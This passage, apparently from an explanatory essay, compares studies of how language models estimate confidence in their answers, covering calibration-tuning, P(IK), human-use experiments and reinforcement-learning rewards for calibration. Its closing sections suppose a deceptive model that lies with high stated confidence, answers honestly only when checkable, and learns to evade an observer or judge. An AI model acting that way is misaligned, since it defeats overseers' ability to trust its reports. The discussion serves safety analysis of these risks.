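- **LoRA + Prompt** drops the extra network and uses the yes/no query, with low-rank matrices trained to improve the reply.

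These matrices are very small. Kapoor and colleagues used rank 8, so for a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Each training run still took about one to three GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), split across four processors.

Probe did worse than LoRA + Prompt, especially on open-ended questions. If it had done as well as the other methods, that would have suggested that the model's features already contained the needed information in a form a simple predictor could read. The features did contain some useful information from the start, but changing them and asking in words both helped.

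The untrained methods failed in different ways. Agreement among ten sampled answers often gave good calibration but separated right answers from wrong ones very poorly. Verbalized confidence ranked answers about as well as the weaker fine-tuning methods did, but its calibration was poor even after temperature scaling. LoRA + Prompt did well on both measures and takes much less computation than sampling because it needs only one extra pass over the answer.

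An AUROC of 0.716 is useful for deciding which answers to check first, but many errors will still get high confidence.

The method doesn't need much data. Kapoor and colleagues trained on as few as 200 graded answers and as many as the full 20,000, then tested on open-ended MMLU. About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat the zero-shot query and the sampling method, and were almost as useful as 20,000. More data kept helping, but the gains slowed after about 5,000.

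Other people had less success with a similar adapter. *Do Language Models know what they know?*, a post on the forum of the AI company Nous Research, describes one for Microsoft's Phi-4, trained on about 20,000 examples. In preliminary results it worked, but not substantially better than the baselines. The test was small and informal, so the evidence is weak, but it is a reason not to assume that the gains on Llama 2 and Mistral 7B carry over to every later model.

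### New subjects, new formats and code

A predictor that works only on questions like its training data would be of limited use. LoRA + Prompt did about equally well on social science, humanities and science questions, even though its training set contained almost no social science, which makes up a good part of MMLU.

Kapoor and colleagues trained models on one question format and tested them on the other. Going from multiple choice to open-ended answers was harder than the reverse. Probe transferred badly in that direction, but LoRA + Prompt did almost as well as when it was trained on open-ended answers, and better than a Probe trained on them. The confidence scores showed no consistent relationship with the length of the answer, so calibration-tuning avoids one of the main problems with using the probability of the text to measure confidence.

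Some questions have no known answer, and a good confidence score should be low for any answer to them. On SelfAware, a dataset of answerable and unanswerable questions, the tuned models gave lower confidence to their answers on the unanswerable questions than the zero-shot query did, and they were well calibrated on the answerable ones. None of this required training the models to refuse. A developer could have the model decline to answer whenever its confidence falls below some threshold.

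Programming was a harder test because the training data contained no code. The models wrote Python solutions to 62 easy problems from LeetCode, a website for practicing programming, and a solution counted as correct only if it passed all the test cases. In this table, "query" is the zero-shot yes/no query and "tuned" is LoRA + Prompt:

| Model | Problems solved | ECE, query | ECE, tuned | AUROC, query | AUROC, tuned |
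|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.2% | 0.410 | 0.464 | 0.569 | 0.800 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.4% | 0.702 | 0.214 | 0.662 | 0.851 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 21.0% | 0.527 | 0.561 | 0.471 | 0.702 |

AUROC rose for all three models, but calibration improved only for Mistral 7B and got slightly worse for the other two. Llama 2 7B solved only two of the 62 problems, so its AUROC of 0.800 depends on how two correct solutions ranked against 60 failures. Its ECE implies that the tuned model's average confidence was between 43% and 50%, although its code almost always failed.

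Transfer could plausibly fail this way. The tuned models had learned something about which answers look wrong, and that carried over to code. But their training didn't show how hard the new problems would be for them, and the temperature scaling couldn't correct for this because its examples contained no code either. A team that wanted to use the scores for programming would probably need to grade at least a few of the model's solutions first.

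### Do people use the scores?

Better confidence scores help only if people act on them. Kapoor and colleagues recruited 181 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and put about 20 in each version of the experiment. Each participant answered 60 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In the main versions, the screen highlighted Mistral 7B Instruct's answer and showed a confidence score, and participants could accept or ignore the answer.

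Kapoor's team had first tried answers from GPT-3.5, which an earlier study had selected to make the model strong in biology, computer science and foreign policy but weak in mathematics. Participants accepted nearly all of the model's suggestions. That was reasonable given how often it was right, but it left little room for confidence scores to change their decisions, so Mistral's answers were a better test.

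The confidence scores came from the zero-shot query, a calibration-tuned model, or a random number generator. The zero-shot scores clustered together, so they gave participants little information. With the tuned scores, participants agreed with the model more often when its confidence was high than when it was low. They mostly ignored the random scores, so they weren't just following whatever number they saw.

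Average accuracy changed little, however. The people who did worst on the questions benefited most. Comments at the end suggest that many participants had made up their own rules. Several began to doubt the model when its confidence fell below 40%, 45% or 50%, while one mostly ignored the number and relied on the model whenever they had no idea themselves. Cutoffs like these depend mainly on whether higher scores go with better answers, so the study supports the value of discrimination more clearly than that of exact calibration.

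Kapoor and colleagues call the study preliminary. Groups of 20 are too small to detect modest differences in accuracy. Participants also learned after each question whether they had been right, so they could judge the model's reliability even without confidence scores. Ordinary users rarely get this feedback, so the scores might matter more to them. However, MMLU questions are hard for non-experts, and the biggest difference in performance was between having the model's help and not having it.

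### What the method costs

Calibration-tuning needs a thousand graded answers. These are easy to collect for trivia or school subjects, where reference answers already exist and another model can do the grading, but hard to collect in a specialty where only a few experts can tell whether an answer is right. The method also assumes that answers are either right or wrong. Kapoor and colleagues limit it to factual questions and warn that its scores could mislead people if developers applied it to other kinds of writing.

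Calibration-tuning also requires access to a model's weights, which the developers of the best-known chatbots don't give to outsiders. A possible workaround is to train an open model to judge a closed model's answers.

The last drawback is that the model needs different weights for answering and for judging its answers. In the workshop paper, when Kapoor and colleagues used the tuned model for both, MMLU accuracy fell from 49.3% to 47.0% and ECE rose from 0.121 to 0.136, despite the penalty against drift. The instructions for one of the models they released, calibration-tuning's *Llama-2-13b-hf-ct-choice*, therefore tell users to switch the LoRA matrices off while the model answers and on while it judges. The matrices are small, so they add little to the memory the model needs.

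Kapoor and colleagues would prefer a single model that both answers questions and estimates its uncertainty, and they expect that developers may eventually need to build uncertainty into initial training or alignment. This is difficult because training changes which questions the model gets right and wrong, so the grades on its earlier answers would keep going out of date.

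## Where the two sides disagree, and what it means for AI safety

Much of the two papers' evidence is compatible, although their titles contradict each other. Kapoor and colleagues found that zero-shot P(True) gives poor confidence scores on open-ended questions. Two years earlier, Kadavath and colleagues had found that it was poorly calibrated, and they got good calibration only by putting graded examples from the same task into the prompt. The 2024 comparison of methods doesn't include such a few-shot version. For P(IK), the 2022 team fine-tuned the whole model on graded answers, which changes far more weights than calibration-tuning does. In the workshop paper, Kapoor and colleagues describe their method as "most closely inspired by" the 2022 study.

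Both groups rely on graded answers, but they disagree about how many a model needs and whether its weights have to change. Neither paper compares twenty graded examples in a prompt with a thousand used for training, although that comparison would test the practical disagreement most directly.

### Was the verbalized baseline fair?

Kapoor and colleagues also tested verbalized confidence, using a two-stage prompt with a single guess. This was one of the weaker variants that Tian and colleagues had tried on ChatGPT. Asking for two guesses worked much better, and temperature scaling, which Kapoor's team also applied, didn't remove the difference:

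| ChatGPT's ECE with a two-stage prompt | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guess | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Two guesses | 0.047 | 0.169 | 0.395 |
| One guess, after temperature scaling | 0.099 | 0.203 | 0.245 |
| Two guesses, after temperature scaling | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.101 |

Kapoor and colleagues reply that they tried several of these strategies and none was consistently better, which matches what Xiong and colleagues found. They chose the single guess because it also works on answers a model has already given. Their reply is plausible for open models like theirs. When Tian and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B Chat for two guesses instead of one, in a one-stage prompt, its ECE on TriviaQA fell only from 0.071 to 0.060, and after temperature scaling it rose slightly. Their single-guess baseline probably understates how much prompting could help the strongest chatbots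 of 2023, but it may be fair to the models Kapoor's team tuned.

### Does a model know anything special about itself?

The two sides disagree more deeply about self-knowledge, the information a model has about its own abilities beyond what another model could infer from the question and answer. Kadavath and colleagues distinguish whether an answer is right, which is a fact about the world, from whether a particular model can answer a question, which is a fact about that model. They wanted P(IK) to measure the model's ability to answer, but it might only measure how hard the question is.

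To find out, Anthropic's researchers took two models with 12 billion weights and the same architecture. The "curated" model had trained on four copies of a high-quality dataset, and the "mixed" model had trained on one copy plus a larger amount of lower-quality web text. The researchers trained a P(IK) predictor for each model on trivia, then looked at the questions that only one model answered correctly.

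| Average P(IK) | 650 questions only the curated model got right | 826 questions only the mixed model got right |
|---|---|---|
| Curated model | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Mixed model | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model's predicted chance of answering correctly was higher on the questions it could answer, but only by about six percentage points. Each predictor was trained on its own model's grades, so it could have produced even this small difference just by learning from those grades which topics its model did well on.

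A second experiment addresses this by also training each model on the other's grades. After training, the mixed model predicted its own successes with an AUROC of 0.872, compared with 0.846 for the curated model. Both models predicted the curated model's successes with an AUROC of 0.863. Self-prediction therefore had an advantage in one of the two cases.

Kapoor and colleagues found no advantage for a model judging its own answers. Mistral 7B learned to judge Llama 2 7B's answers better, by AUROC, than Llama 2 7B itself did. The researchers conclude that uncertainty estimates are probably not specific to one model.

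Kapoor and coauthors also investigated what a tuned model learns, using the analogy of a friend, Alice, who dabbles in many languages. Someone who speaks only English could predict her mistakes from a spreadsheet of her error rates in each language, while someone who learned the languages could check what she said. To test which of these the tuned model resembles, they replaced the model's answers in the training data with incorrect answer options but kept the original grades. A model trained on this data can learn which questions tend to be answered wrongly, but not which answers are right.

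The result was surprisingly good, about as good as Probe, but much worse than training on the real answers, so calibration-tuning seems to teach some of both. Classifiers that used general-purpose sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of a text) also did about as well as Probe. Much of what Probe found in a model's features may therefore be available to anyone who reads the question and answer.

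These experiments contradict the 2022 ones less directly than they seem to, because P(IK) is based on the question alone, while Kapoor's judges are also given an answer. A judge with more knowledge can check that answer. Mistral 7B, for example, did far better than Llama 2 7B on the coding test, and its better knowledge could outweigh a small amount of self-knowledge in Llama.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) removes this difference by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU. When the models could see the answers, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. When they saw only the questions, which makes the comparison fairer for the weaker model, neither predicted its own correctness better than the other model did.

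That is the best evidence for Kapoor's side, but it may have a weakness. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) points out that if two models succeed and fail on the same questions, predicting one model's results is nearly the same as predicting the other's, so comparing them would not reveal any private knowledge. The 2022 table avoids this problem because it includes only questions on which the models differed, and it does show a small effect.

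The evidence for self-knowledge is more favorable when the subject is a model's own behavior. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a strict test: a model should report on its own state better than another model can from the same prompt and output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) finds mixed evidence from comparisons of this kind. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations, and it beat a second model trained on the same behavior. But when Song and colleagues asked models which sentences were grammatical, each model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

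*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) found that an "observer" built from an assistant's own weights answered questions about the assistant's behavior better than outside models trained on the same data. But a model could have useful access to what it is about to do and still have little special insight into whether its answer to a chemistry question is true.

### Do current models still need teaching?

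Kapoor's team tuned models that are now old, and prompting works better on newer ones. The best evidence is still *ConfidenceBench*, by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026). Its 200 multiple-choice questions are split evenly among spatial puzzles, exact calculations, the wording of well-known books, and facts that a model has no way to know. One of the "unknowable" questions is what color a particular kiosk in Madrid was on April 1, 2026.

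Claude Opus 4.6, which shared the best Brier score, got 76% of its answers right. Anthropic's models improved with successive versions. Opus went from 0.191 to 0.149 to 0.103, and Sonnet from 0.251 to 0.183 to 0.145. But Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.213, was among the models that did worse than the random guesser.

Good scores on this test require less self-assessment than one might think. Imagine a model that gets 25% of the unknowable questions right and 90% of all the others. If it does nothing more than recognize the unknowable ones, stating 25% for those and 90% for the rest, its Brier score is

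$$\frac{50 \times 0.25 \times 0.75 + 150 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{200} \approx 0.114,$$

which would beat all but two of the 15 models. It would have no idea which of its other answers were wrong. Recognizing an unanswerable question is useful, but it's much easier than noticing a slip in a calculation.

*ConfidenceBench* can't settle whether models must be taught calibration, because outsiders don't know whether the models' developers rewarded it in training. Its questions are also multiple-choice, whereas Kapoor's strongest claims are about open-ended answers.

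ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite the 2024 paper, but not for its main result. They cite it for the claim that RLHF distorts a model's internal probabilities, as a reason to ask for confidence in words. This is an odd use of a paper that mentions RLHF mainly as something that might improve calibration.

The preregistered study by Michael and colleagues gives another reason to think that later training matters. On their life-expectancy test, reasoning models and ordinary chat models were about equally accurate, scoring 54.2% and 52.8%. But the reasoning models' stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the chat models. Accuracy was too similar to explain this difference, and the study doesn't show which part of the reasoning models' training explains it.

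### Missing knowledge or a bad readout?

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) think that models already contain a good signal of how accurate they are but fail to use it when stating confidence. They studied three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights, sampling 50 answers to each question to measure how often the model got it right. They trained a linear probe to predict this rate from the model's activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual rate.

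A similar probe could predict stated confidence, but it used an almost unrelated direction in the activations. The cosine similarity between the two directions, which would be 1 if they were the same and 0 if they were at right angles, stayed below 0.04. When the model was asked to solve a problem and rate its confidence in one reply, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy opposed each other, with a similarity as low as −0.63. They were weakly aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26, when the request for confidence was separate.

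Miao and Ungar added a vector to the model's activations to push its stated confidence toward the probe's estimate. This improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

Their result fits with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that base models' sampled answers are well calibrated. That finding covers four datasets and doesn't cover stated confidence, but it suggests that part of the teaching is getting a model to report information it already has.

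The repair still requires teaching, because the probe is trained on graded answers. It also uses activations from before the model answers, so, like P(IK), it may mostly detect hard questions. The 0.80 correlation doesn't show that the signal is specific to the model, because Miao and Ungar didn't compare their probe with one trained on a different model's activations.

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, shows how such teaching can go wrong. He trained Gemma 3 4B to state confidence that matched how many of its ten sampled answers to a question were right. Following his preregistered plan, he kept only the questions where the model's most common answer was correct, so almost every training example had a high confidence target. The AUROC of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

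When he put the 893 excluded questions back, it rose to 0.774. This result was exploratory. The model learned to output little except 5% or 95%, and its accuracy on trivia dropped by 7.5 percentage points. Even so, the failure makes sense, because a model can't learn when to be unsure from examples it nearly always gets right.

### Rewarding good calibration

Developers now train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer. The reward is the same whatever confidence the model states, so it does not directly train the model to state its confidence accurately. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) concludes that calibration "does not emerge from a correctness reward" and needs training of its own, which is close to Kapoor's position in 2024.

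An obvious remedy is to include confidence in the reward. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), researchers at MIT subtract a Brier penalty:

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

Here $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at 90% confidence but only −0.04 at 20%. A right answer earns 0.99 at 90% and 0.36 at 20%. The model does best by answering correctly and stating its true chance of being right. In their experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, and this reward improved it.

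Training may not improve discrimination, however. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three open reasoning models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. When they trained one of them, Qwen3-8B, with the Brier reward, its ECE fell but its AUROC didn't rise. The model had shifted its stated confidence among a few high values without learning to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

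The cause is that reinforcement learning gives feedback only on what a model tries. If the model states confidence value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the push that training gives to that value's logit $\eta_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J),$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating that value and $J$ is the average reward over all values. Suppose 40% would be the right confidence for a hard question but the model states it only once in a thousand tries. However good that choice is, the push toward it is multiplied by 0.001.

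Wang and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning, using examples that cover the whole range of confidence. The target confidence for each response is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the response's grade, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model gets a question right 70% of the time, its right answers get a target of 85% and its wrong ones 35%. The average target is still 70%, but the different targets also train the model to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Adding this stage improved both calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried.

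### What confidence scores could do for safety

Kadavath and colleagues studied calibration because they wanted honest AI systems. They use honesty as an umbrella term for five overlapping things:

- **Truthfulness:** giving accurate information and using sources properly.
- **Calibration:** assigning probabilities that match how often things turn out to be true.
- **Self-knowledge:** knowing what one knows and predicting one's own behavior.
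- **Explainability:** revealing one's reasoning completely and faithfully.
- **Non-deceptiveness:** not learning to lie, for instance because people reward pleasant misconceptions.

Their experiments deal with the first three. A model could do well on all three and still hide its reasoning or deceive people when it had something to gain.

Within those limits, a system with good confidence scores can decline to answer when confidence is low, pass the question to a stronger model, or ask a person to check. If an error costs $1,000 and a $50 review always catches it, review is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 5%, so the system should request one whenever confidence is below 95%.

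If the model assigns 97% confidence to answers that are right only 85% of the time, the system skips the review, saving $50 but losing $150 on average. A fixed threshold like this needs calibration, while reviewers who can check only some answers mostly need discrimination.

Both uses become less reliable on unfamiliar tasks, where P(IK) was often badly calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues were particularly concerned about systems that know things people don't. Their models learned by imitating human text, and their experiments don't distinguish the truth from what people say is true. Training on graded answers has a related problem because someone has to know the right answers.

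They also warn that their work doesn't address deception. A model that had learned to deceive people could give a false answer and then report high confidence in it. Good calibration on ordinary test questions wouldn't rule this out.

### Would a second model help?

Kapoor and colleagues see a practical benefit in their result with Mistral and Llama, since one strong model could estimate the uncertainty of many others, including closed ones. A separate judge might also catch a deceptive model that misreports its own confidence, but they didn't test this, so what follows is inference.

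A separate judge would remove the most obvious problem, which is that the model grades its own answers. It should work best on questions where the judge has enough knowledge to detect a false answer. But Mistral was probably the stronger model in Kapoor's experiment, while a judge of the most advanced systems would often be the weaker one. The 2022 results suggest that judging a stronger model is harder, since models of every size were better at sorting right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models. Two models trained on similar data may also make the same mistakes.

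Graded examples have another weakness as a defense against deception. If a model answered honestly whenever people could check and lied only when they couldn't, it would get excellent grades. A judge trained on those grades could then rate the model's lies as likely to be true.

An observer built from the model's own weights might notice more, as *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* suggests, but it might also inherit the model's tendencies. The paper leaves this question open and recommends against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer.

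A cautious developer might use both an outside judge, which is more independent, and an observer, which has better access, and have a person review the cases where they disagree. This wouldn't catch a lie that both missed.
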